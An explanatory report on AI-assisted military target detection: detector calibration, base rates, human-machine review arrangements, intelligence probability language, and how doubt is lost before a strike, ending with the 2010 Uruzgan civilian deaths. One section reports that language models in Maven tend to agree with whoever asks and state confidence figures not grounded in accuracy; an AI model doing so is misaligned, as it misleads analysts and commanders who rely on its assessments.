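Calibration holds for conditions like those in which developers measured it, but *Generalization Under Scrutiny* reports that it often fails when conditions change. The detector may then give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones, and the error can differ by class, object size or region. The survey also reports that calibration can worsen even after developers have successfully adapted the rest of the model to the new setting.

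The best-known military case dates from 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had learned from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

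If Simpson meant that the average score was 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points. Simpson may instead have meant that the program gave high scores in nine cases out of ten. The test is an example of miscalibration, but Simpson did not say how many images it used, so it is a poor basis for estimating how large the problem usually is.

Simpson blamed the training data, and good data on enemy weapons is scarce. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told the same outlet that models become brittle when most of their training images come from one vantage point. Photographing Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle is harder than filming more pedestrians for driverless cars, so some developers use artificial images instead. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says one algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images.

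Terrain, weather, damage and disguise can all make a model less accurate. The review reports that Maven's algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson told Bateman that the early models suited neither the country nor the tanks, and that the Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The soldiers Probasco's team interviewed noticed a similar decline when the weather changed. In each case people could see the problem and had developers to call. But a camouflage net may hide the features a model relies on without visibly changing its other results. Decoys are harder still because they are built to look like real targets, and the more convincing the decoy, the higher its score will be.

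Changed conditions can also make the threshold less reliable. Suppose that, among the same 20,000 objects, snow reduces the share of launchers flagged from 90 to 60 percent and triples the false-alarm rate to 6 percent. The software now raises about 1,200 alerts, of which 12 are right. The share of correct alerts has fallen from 4 percent to 1 percent, but each alert may look as convincing on the screen as before.

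A change in the base rate can be enough to make a confidence score misleading. For example, if developers calibrate a detector on a test set in which half the vehicles are launchers, a score of 0.98 means a 98 percent chance that a vehicle in that set is a launcher. In an area where only one object in a thousand is a launcher, the same score means a chance of about 5 percent, even if launchers and lorries look exactly as they did in the test.

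Recalibrating on local images could correct the scores, but only if someone knows what the images show. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that temperature scaling and similar methods assume labelled examples from the same conditions. In a war, analysts may never learn whether a vehicle that drove away was a launcher. Test samples are also small when targets are rare. If a detector finds 18 of 20 launchers in a test, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 97 percent.

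Research on the problem continues, mostly outside the military. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested ways of correcting detectors' confidence scores on three-dimensional road scenes with ten classes of object, many of them small, such as traffic cones. Two methods designed for flat images performed poorly. The paper's own variant of temperature scaling did better than the ordinary version in almost all cases. A calibration method that works on one kind of scene may therefore need retesting before a fusion centre relies on it for another.

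### Published accuracy figures

Few accuracy figures for military detection are public, and most describe old systems. Project Maven first deployed its algorithms in December 2017, to label video from ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives an accuracy of about 80 percent a week after the trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports less favourable results from Manson's book. Special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. During a raid, it later spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of Maven's detections in that period were wrong.

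These accounts may be compatible. "Accuracy" in the first may mean the share of objects that were labelled correctly, while Kraus describes the share of detections that were wrong. As the launcher example shows, a detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The trials also took place in different countries.

The most quoted comparison of machine and human accuracy became public in 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, states that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, against 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training data was weighted towards desert scenes, and Maven's success rate was lower in other terrain. These figures are also out of date, since developers have retrained and replaced many of the models.

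Even for its time, the comparison is incomplete, because the summary does not give either side's false-alarm rate or how long the analysts had for each image. If 60 percent was the share of targets found, and Maven had wrongly flagged 2 percent of other objects, then among 20,000 objects it would have found 12 of the 20 launchers and raised about 400 false alerts. Analysts with an 84 percent hit rate would have found about 17 launchers if they had examined every object. But at two minutes per object, two analysts could not have examined all 20,000 in a night, and the software could check far more objects than they could.

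More recent official statements mostly concern speed and volume. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) reports that NGA received millions of detections a day and had cut the time lag of its models by 80 percent in a year. Whitworth said nothing in targeting was "more vital" than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, then said the best way to measure a year's progress was how quickly the models reached a prediction. Speed doesn't show whether a prediction is right. If 95 percent of one million daily detections were correct, 50,000 a day would still be wrong. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy".

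NGA has begun to accredit models, which may eventually produce better evidence. By May 2025 it had approved two, one of them for its own part of Maven, under criteria that include a "model card", a standard summary of a model's properties. *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports a later campaign that lets companies put computer-vision models through a 90-day validation process. Accreditation at least means that someone other than the developer has examined the model. Its value to an analyst depends on whether the tests covered the terrain, sensor and target in question. Whitworth told GovCIO Media (*NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*) that the agency keeps many models because it can tailor them to different situations. A result for one model therefore may not apply to another.

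Manson's 2026 account gives some newer results, but no percentages. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition aboard drones had not been successful. Maven algorithms trained on a large amount of Pacific data could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and the effort stalled partly because software arrived late and was hard to fit to different drones. Commercial computer vision has improved a great deal since 2021, so Maven's current models probably do better than 60 percent. Military Times was still repeating Simpson's figures of 25 and 90 percent in 2026, and described them as coming from "real conditions", although Simpson had been talking about a test.

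### Why a language model's confidence is different

Maven's users can now also ask a language model questions, and its answers may come with a confidence figure. Suppose an analyst asks about the fuel lorries that have gathered at three sites over four nights. The model's output is that a missile unit is probably preparing to move and, when asked for its confidence, it gives a figure of 90 percent. The model produces this figure differently from the way a detector produces a score of 0.90, although the two look alike.

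A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are mathematically similar to a detector's scores, but they concern the text rather than the events it describes. A model may give "move" a high probability because sentences about missile units often continue that way. The same statement can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is not the probability that its content is true.

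The model generates its stated "90 percent" as text, in the same way as the rest of its answer. Unless developers have trained it to match such figures to outcomes, the figure is not based on how often the model has been right. Much of its training text comes from people, who are typically not good at giving calibrated confidence, as Nalisnick and colleagues observe. A model can also use analysts' phrases for confidence without having made the assessment that those phrases normally describe.

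The wording of the question may affect the answer. Manson told Bateman that algorithms tend to agree with the person asking, so an analyst who asks "Are they getting ready to move?" could get a firmer yes than one who asks what the lorries are doing. Manson also mentioned a safeguard in which the AI checks its answer before giving it. This may catch slips, but the same model does the checking with the same information. Asking ten times and counting the matching answers has a similar limit, because it measures how consistent the model is, and a false report in the source material can produce the same mistake every time.

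The answer also depends on detections that have their own scores. If the pattern is based on 60 unchecked alerts from a detector like the one in the launcher example, only two or three are likely to be right. The language model would need that proportion to give a sensible figure, and a list of labels and scores does not include it.

Testers could calibrate a language model's statements much as they do a detector's scores, by collecting several hundred answers marked "90 percent" and checking how many were true. This would be slow, because a prediction that a unit will move may take days to resolve and few cases are alike enough to group, whereas testers can run a detector on thousands of labelled vehicles in an afternoon. CSIS describes what the language models in Maven do but gives no calibration results for them. Any results from before the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's model in 2026 would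 not apply to ChatGPT or Grok.

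## How can human judgement and machine scores be combined?

A fusion centre can divide the work between an analyst and a detector in four main ways. The detector can flag objects for the analyst to verify. The analyst can judge an image first and see the detector's score afterwards. The analyst and detector can assess the image separately, with another person settling disagreements. Finally, the detector can decide the clear cases and defer the uncertain ones to the analyst. Each arrangement lets different errors through, even with the same analyst and detector.

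In the invented launcher example, software examined 20,000 objects, 20 of which were launchers. It raised 18 correct alerts and about 400 false ones.

### The machine flags and a person verifies

As in Maven, the analyst opens each of the 418 alerts and accepts or rejects the label. A reviewer who judges the vehicle from the image and ignores the machine's label might accept 85 percent of the true alerts and 5 percent of the false ones. The accepted alerts would then include 15 launchers and 20 other vehicles, so about 43 percent would be correct, up from 4 percent before review.

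The odds calculation used for the alerts gives the same result. Its multiplier, called a likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the evidence turns up with launchers than with other vehicles:

odds after review = (18 ÷ 400) × (0.85 ÷ 0.05) = 0.045 × 17 ≈ 0.77

Odds of 0.77 to 1 equal a probability of about 43 percent.

A reviewer who is swayed by the machine might accept 95 percent of the true alerts and 20 percent of the false ones. This reviewer would accept 17 launchers and 80 other vehicles, so only about 18 percent of the accepted alerts would be right. The reviewer's likelihood ratio falls from 17 to less than 5, because many of the acceptances just repeat the alert. Compared with the independent reviewer, this one accepts two more launchers but also 60 more false alerts.

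Even the 43 percent may be optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. A lorry with a long pipe under a tarpaulin may fool both for the same reason. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 5 percent of ordinary lorries could accept far more of those that have already fooled a detector, so a centre should measure its reviewers' error rate on false alerts that the detector has actually produced.

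Verification cannot recover the two launchers that the software never flagged, and the reviewer adds some misses by rejecting true alerts.

### The person judges first and then sees the score

An analyst can look at the image with the machine's box and score hidden, write down "probably a lorry", and only then see the machine's output. This gives the centre a judgement that the score could not have influenced. A sharp disagreement, such as a score of 0.95 for "launcher", also gives the analyst a reason to go back and check the wheel spacing.

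The benefit of hiding the score depends on whether the analyst's first or revised answer counts. If analysts change their first answers whenever the machine disagrees, the final list could be as poor as the one from the reviewer who was swayed by the score. Hiding the score also achieves little if the software sends only images it has flagged, because analysts then know that every image they receive was flagged. The watch chief could mix in unflagged images, but adding one for every alert would double the night's work and would be very unlikely to find the two missed launchers among nearly 19,600 unflagged objects.

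Showing analysts the image before the machine's score may not be enough by itself to reduce their reliance on the score. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) cites a 2006 experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people depended on an aid to a similar extent whether they saw its cue before or after the image. Requiring analysts to write down their answer before the score appears is a stronger measure.

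### Both judge independently and a third person settles disagreements

An analyst and a machine can catch each other's misses if both assess the same objects. When the independent analyst looks at all 20,000 objects without seeing the alerts, the centre needs a rule for disagreements. Requiring both to classify an object as a launcher gives the same result as verification, with 15 launchers and 20 other vehicles. If one classification is enough, the centre finds almost all 20 launchers, along with nearly 1,400 other vehicles. Bartlett and McCarley also describe settling each disagreement by a coin toss, which here would select 17 or 18 launchers and about 700 other vehicles.

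A third person as skilled as the first analyst would settle disagreements much better than a coin toss. The centre would forward 19 launchers and 88 other vehicles. But this person would have about 1,360 disagreements to settle, and the first analyst would need some 670 hours to examine every object at two minutes each. Double searching is realistic only for a small area, such as a depot with 200 vehicles.

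A version that takes less work can be used in the ordinary alert queue. A second reviewer rechecks the 383 alerts that the first reviewer rejected. This recovers two of the three launchers among them but also accepts 19 more false alerts.

Extra reviewers help much less if they have all seen the same cue. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) gave people a drone surveillance task in virtual reality, with poor light and an AI cue on the screen, then combined individual answers to simulate teams. A majority vote of eight people was right 99 percent of the time when the cue was correct and about 43 percent when it was wrong. Pairs were right 47 percent of the time with a wrong cue, so adding members slightly reduced accuracy. The experiment used deliberately misleading cues, so its results apply better to successful decoys than to a detector's ordinary mistakes.

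Medicine provides some evidence for making human and AI judgements separately and then combining them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors. The study did not test having a third person rule on disagreements, and its cases were not designed to deceive.

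### The machine defers uncertain cases

Every detector with a threshold already decides most cases without human review. In the launcher example, it dismisses nearly 19,600 objects this way. A centre could also forward the highest-scoring alerts without review. Twelve alerts score above 0.95, and eight of these are launchers. If the analyst checks only the other 406, the centre forwards 16 or 17 launchers and about 24 other vehicles. This saves only 12 reviews, and four false alerts go forward unreviewed.

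Deferral, in which the system passes only uncertain cases to an analyst, saves more time when many cases are clear, but it does not catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence. A good decoy may score 0.97 and never reach the analyst, while the analyst carefully reviews a badly lit launcher that scored 0.55.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral on written questions that ranged from factual search to detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online answered independently. The researchers used confidence thresholds to choose between the human and machine answers. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time, the majority of human raters 49.9 percent, and the best combination 69.3 percent. The study was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4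 points.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying them. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Written conversations are very different from drone images, and the raters had no special training, but analysts face the same problem of deception when an enemy uses decoys.

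Nalisnick and colleagues give a theoretical reason why deferral is hard. A system that assigns cases to a person or a machine must identify the cases where the person would do better, and it cannot do this if the person has information that the system lacks. For example, an analyst may have just read an intercept that places a missile unit in the valley. The routing software has only an image with a low score for "launcher", so it dismisses the image.

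Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a more flexible scheme for military planning, in which the machine's authority changes at a rate of k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ. T is the person's trust in the machine, S is how closely the person's and machine's pictures of the situation match, σ is uncertainty, and the three k's are weights. At their example's starting values, the second and third terms cancel, so trust alone makes the machine's authority rise, even though uncertainty is high. They tested the scheme only in a computer simulation, with no human participants.

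The table compares several versions of the four arrangements. All figures are invented and assume independent reviewers except where marked.

| Arrangement | Human reviews | Launchers passed on, of 20 | Other vehicles passed on | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 18 | 400 | 4% |
| One reviewer | 418 | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| One reviewer, swayed by the machine | 418 | 17 | 80 | 18% |
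| Second reviewer rechecks rejected alerts | about 800 | 18 | 39 | 31% |
| Alerts above 0.95 skip review | 406 | 16 or 17 | 24 | 41% |
| Analyst and machine search everything, third person settles disagreements | about 21,400 | 19 | 88 | 18% |

The single independent reviewer produces the list with the lowest share of false alarms but misses a quarter of the launchers. A commander who fears a missile attack on a city might prefer the 31 percent list, if the centre has the staff and time to check it further.

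### Independent evidence and circular reporting

The cleanest of these lists still contains more other vehicles than launchers, so the centre looks for evidence beyond the image. Suppose a radio receiver picks up a missile unit's signals near 80 percent of launchers and near 4 percent of other vehicles. A detected signal then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the odds that a vehicle is a launcher from 0.77 to about 15, and the probability from 43 percent to about 94 percent. Of the 35 accepted vehicles, 12 launchers and about one other vehicle have such a signal nearby. The other three launchers have none, perhaps because their crews are keeping radio silence.

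The multiplication is valid only if the receiver's errors are unrelated to the earlier ones. A second report drawn from the same image does not meet this condition, because its writer would have produced the same report from that image whether the vehicle was a launcher or a lorry that looked like one. The report's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 43 percent. An analyst who treats it as a separate source with a ratio of 20 will put the probability at 94 percent.

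Circular reporting is the intelligence term for counting one piece of evidence twice because it has come back by another route. For example, an analyst writes "probable launcher" in the log at 02:15. A partner headquarters copies the entry into its own summary. At 02:35 a language model condenses that summary to "partner reporting indicates a launcher in the valley", and the analyst takes this as outside confirmation. To catch the error, someone has to trace each report back to its original sensor or observer. Reports that trace back to one image count once, however many headquarters have repeated them.

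Dependence can also be partial. Two pictures taken a minute apart by the same drone share an angle and the weather, so the second adds some information, but less than a picture from another direction would. An enemy can also create dependence on purpose. If five of the 20 wrongly accepted vehicles are decoys with dummy transmitters, and the receiver picks up four of them, the vehicles with signals now include about 12 launchers and five others. Launchers then make up about 73 percent of the vehicles with signals, instead of 94 percent.

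Formulas that combine a person's answer with a machine's can double-count in the same way. In a method by Kerrigan and colleagues, the combined probability of a label is proportional to c × f, where f is the model's probability for the label and c is how often the person gives this answer when the label is true. The method assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the model's. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that if a model has already extracted everything an image can reveal, adding an informed person's reading of the same image makes the combined probability wrong.

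They also tested the method on 28,997 human classifications of photographs, where the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined result. In a test on skin lesions, the model received the image, while a simulated person received only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body. The best-calibrated model gave the best combined result in that test.

In the launcher example, a second look at the same image helps because a detector that raises 400 false alerts leaves much of the information in the image unused. That second look will add less as detectors improve, but the analyst's knowledge of the intercept, or of what stood beside the tree line last week, will stay useful for longer.

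### Do teams beat their better member?

In studies, human-machine teams usually perform better than the person alone, but often perform worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the spread of the individual results. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = +0.64, a medium to large gain) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, a small loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as an analyst does when accepting or rejecting a label.

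How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the team beat both (+0.46), and when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people were 55 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. On pictures of birds, the AI was again 73 percent accurate, but people reached 81 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

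This pattern is fairly encouraging for the older Maven test, in which analysts did better than the software, but it would be less so if newer models now outperform analysts on single images. In more than 95 percent of the systems behind the pooled figures, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the figures mainly describe that arrangement. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular fusion centre. Vaccaro and colleagues note that where law or ethics rules out a machine acting alone, comparing the combination with people alone can be more useful.

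Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments examined the loss more closely. In three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 people at an Australian university, participants judged whether speckled images were mostly orange or mostly blue. They knew that an automated aid was right 93 percent of the time. Using it raised their accuracy from about 84 percent to about 90 percent, but they would have done better by copying the aid every time.

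The experiments measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone tells signal from noise regardless of any general leaning towards "yes" or "no". It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve. In the first experiment, people alone reached about 2.0, the aid 3.0 and the team about 2.6. If two judges are independent, the ideal combined score is √(2.0² + 3.0²), or about 3.6, which corresponds to about 96 percent accuracy. The participants therefore missed most of the possible benefit.

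In two of the experiments, participants also saw the strength of the aid's evidence as a number, much like a confidence score. They did no better with the number than without it. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which analysts rarely do, but they were judging coloured patterns, which lack the context an experienced analyst could draw on.

The shortfall also appears in tasks nearer to imagery work. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people searching X-ray images for knives made poor use of a 93 percent reliable aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85 or 96 percent reliability improved people's discrimination, but one with 60 percent did not. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes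 five face-matching experiments in which people improved with an algorithm's help, but the teams never performed as well as the algorithm alone. Participants overturned some of the algorithm's correct decisions and failed to correct some of its errors.

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) reports that working video annotators who started from AI suggestions were more accurate than unaided annotators or the AI alone, and finished sooner than unaided annotators. The unaided annotators did better than the AI, so the result fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

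Part of the disappointing average may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten told participants in any condition whether their answers were right, and the typical study had 30 trials and no practice. Teams scored +0.12 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got this feedback, and −0.17 when they did not. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied feedback as part of its experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

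*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) gives firmer support because it tested learning directly. In the study, 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, with the AI's confidence as the only useful clue. The AI was well calibrated for some participants and overconfident or underconfident for others. In all three cases, participants' accuracy rose from between 55 and 62 percent in the first ten trials to between 86 and 88 percent in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44 percent of participants failed to learn the pattern. Here too, participants had an advantage over analysts because they got feedback right after each answer.

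*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) has the participants and task most like those of a fusion centre's night shift. Thirty-six active-duty military personnel, all formally trained in the task, searched sonar images of the seabed for threats while staying awake for more than 24 hours. An imperfect aid highlighted possible targets. Accuracy with the aid held steady, but the participants' confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right, and they trusted the aid less. The effect may be smaller at the end of a normal 12-hour shift. But if tired analysts are less able to tell when they are wrong, a rule that sends a case to a third person whenever the analyst feels unsure will miss more errors towards morning.

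## How does confidence reach the commander who decides?

An analyst who has weighed the video, the model's score and the intercept must pass the result to people who have seen none of them. Intelligence services have standard scales for stating how probable a judgement is and how good its evidence is. In an urgent case, however, people share the judgement through speech, chat messages and map symbols, which leave little room to state either.

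### Probability words, confidence levels and source ratings

American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The current text, *Analytic Standards* (2015), divides probability into seven ranges and gives each two terms, so "likely" and "probable" both mean 55 to 80 percent. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar "Probability Yardstick" that British analysts use.

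| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
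| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% or more |

The two scales can give different impressions of the same judgement. In the invented launcher example, a vehicle had about a 43 percent chance of being a launcher after an independent reviewer had accepted it from the image alone. An American analyst would call that "unlikely" and a British one a "realistic possibility". With a supporting intercept the chance rose to about 94 percent, which falls into one of the gaps between the British ranges, between "highly likely" and "almost certain". Words are preferred to numbers in the British guidance because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise.

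Both countries treat confidence as separate from likelihood. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, and analytic confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support that estimate. Someone who has examined a coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is even. An analyst with a single old report may judge a vehicle "very likely" to be a launcher but have low confidence, because the next report could overturn that judgement. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two.

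British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from. The American directive lists possible grounds for confidence, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but does not define the levels. The US National Intelligence University reports that analysts and agencies have therefore set the boundaries between levels inconsistently. "Moderate confidence" from two agencies may describe evidence of different quality.

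NATO's letter-and-number rating applies to a single report rather than to the final judgement. The letter grades the source's reliability, from A for "completely reliable" to E for "unreliable", with F if nobody can judge it. The number grades the information's truth, from 1 for "confirmed by other sources" to 5 for "improbable", with 6 if nobody can judge it. A B2 report comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. When reporting is circular, an analyst may mistake a copied report for a second source and wrongly improve the rating from 3 to 1.

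A model's score does not convert directly into any of these. In the example's invented figures, only six of the 62 alerts scored between 0.80 and 0.95 were launchers. A score of 0.87 for "launcher" therefore means about 10 percent, or "very unlikely", though it looks like "very likely". Testing on local images could turn the score into a usable probability that the label is correct. It still would not yield a confidence level, which also covers the other sources and the analyst's reasoning. It would not yield a NATO rating either, because the camera may be completely reliable while the label on a snowy image is doubtful.

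"Reasonable certainty", NATO's standard for positive identification, has no equivalent on these scales either, because the doctrine gives no percentage for it. "Likely" can mean 56 percent, which few people would call reasonable certainty. The commander decides, under the rules for the operation, whether 82 percent is enough. The standard also concerns a different question, whether the object is a lawful target. An analyst may be almost certain that a building used to be a barracks but have no recent evidence about who lives there now.

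### What readers take the words to mean

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave the best-known warning about such words in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

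Fixed definitions help only if readers use them. Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale on 924 people online (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019). Without any guide, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time. When the range appeared in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66 percent of the time. Providing the range through a link or a pop-up did not help much. The participants were not commanders, but the result suggests that a definition kept in a separate manual will have little effect on how someone reads an urgent message.

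Military readers, too, disagree about what probability phrases and ratings mean. Richards Heuer, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes a test in which 23 NATO officers gave a percentage for each of a series of probability phrases. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on many of the others. Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains about hypothetical reports carrying letter-and-number ratings. Their interpretations varied considerably, and the number influenced them more than the letter. Both groups were small and the tests are old, but later work with the public has found similar disagreement.

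Official meanings have also changed. SIDtoday's *Write Right* (2005), a leaked article from the National Security Agency's (NSA) internal newsletter, reports that the agency's style manual once suggested "possible" for 20 percent confidence and "probable" for 80. By 2005 the agency was advising its reporters to use whatever terms they were comfortable with and could defend. A reader who learned the older rule would take "probable" in an intercept report to mean 80 percent, the top of its range in today's directive.

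### One assessment on its way to the commander

Suppose the analyst in the launcher example allows for decoys, puts the chance that the vehicle is a launcher at about 73 percent, and writes that it is "likely" a launcher. In the next sentence, the analyst states moderate confidence and gives four reasons for caution. The enemy has decoys with dummy transmitters, the intercept locates the missile unit only to within the valley, cloud interrupted the tracking, and the object on the vehicle's back looks like a missile but may not be one.

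The table follows this assessment through an invented but plausible chain.

| Step | What the next person receives | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's written assessment | A likely launcher, moderate confidence, four caveats | Nothing |
| Watch chief, by voice | A probable launcher on which video and intercept agree, with a short break in tracking | The confidence level, the decoys and the intercept's vague location |
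| Chat message to the operations centre | A launcher, its coordinates and a warning that it may leave by 02:50 | "Probable" and the break in tracking |
| Map symbol | An enemy missile launcher at an exact point | The kinds of evidence, and the doubt about whether it is loaded |
| Commander | A listed target and nine minutes to decide | Any sign that the analyst had doubts |

Each person has a reason to shorten the message. The watch chief has other alerts waiting, and people in a busy chat room often read only the first few words. But the watch chief has also added the word "agree". The analyst's two pieces of evidence were consistent with each other, but "agree" makes the intercept sound like confirmation that this particular vehicle is a launcher.

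Another problem is that the map can show location far more precisely than doubt. Under the US and NATO symbol standards, staff can mark an object as "suspect" instead of "hostile" and attach a letter-and-number rating. The symbols have no dedicated place for a probability, and users often hide extra text to keep the map readable. Specialists may have measured the coordinates to the metre, and a reader can easily mistake that accuracy for certainty about what is there.

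The lost uncertainty could change the commander's decision. If a commander strikes ten vehicles that each have a 73 percent chance of being launchers, on average two or three will be something else. A commander who knew that might wait for another picture, or choose a smaller weapon if there were houses nearby. The commander can ask how sure the analyst is, but an operations officer who has seen only the chat message cannot answer, and going back to the analyst uses up some of the nine minutes.

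ODNI's directive offers limited help here. It covers "analytic products" and allows agencies to apply its standards to suit each product's purpose and timetable. Staff may well treat the written assessment as the product and the chat message as mere coordination, even though the operations centre acts on the message.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles full of civilians in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan. No AI took part. People watching the video reported possible children, but their reports changed before they reached the officer who ordered the strike.

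The operation began at 02:45, when three Chinook helicopters took off from a remote American base, according to a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020). US special forces and Afghan troops were going to the village of Khod to fight insurgents. A drone then found three vehicles on a main road about seven miles from the troops, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*. The passengers came from poor villages in the neighbouring province of Daikundi. *Under Afghan Skies (1)* lists men looking for work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, and families travelling to medical appointments or to see relatives.

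Video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, called screeners, watched the video from a Predator drone and typed their observations to its crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The crew radioed the ground force's air controller, who directs aircraft for the troops. The controller advised the ground force commander, who could order the strike. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the controller tells an aircrew "We really need PID", meaning positive identification, before they can start dropping bombs. The commander at first thought the vehicles were too far away and decided to wait. At 05:34 the gunship that had also been watching them left, and the Predator crew became the main link between the video and the ground force.

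David Cloud of the Los Angeles Times obtained transcripts of the crew's conversations and described them in *Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy* (2011). When the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, the crew reacted with disbelief. The pilot complained that the screeners had not written "possible" child, and that they were quicker to report children than rifles. The crew later told the controller that the screeners had counted 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, and the crew said they thought early teens. A later update mentioned only one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

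In this exchange, the description changed from a child to a possible child, then to an adolescent, then to someone who might be a fighter. The first change made a child's presence seem less likely, and the second raised the reported age. The controller then treated the adolescent as a potential threat instead of as evidence that families were in the vehicles, which removed most of the warning's force. No single change was large, but the commander received a report very different from the screeners' first one and had no easy way to discover the difference.

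Commanders concluded that the vehicles carried insurgents trying to outflank the troops, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. Helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles and stopped when the crews saw women. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Cloud later gave the American count as 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the passengers' villages said 23 had died, including boys aged three and four.

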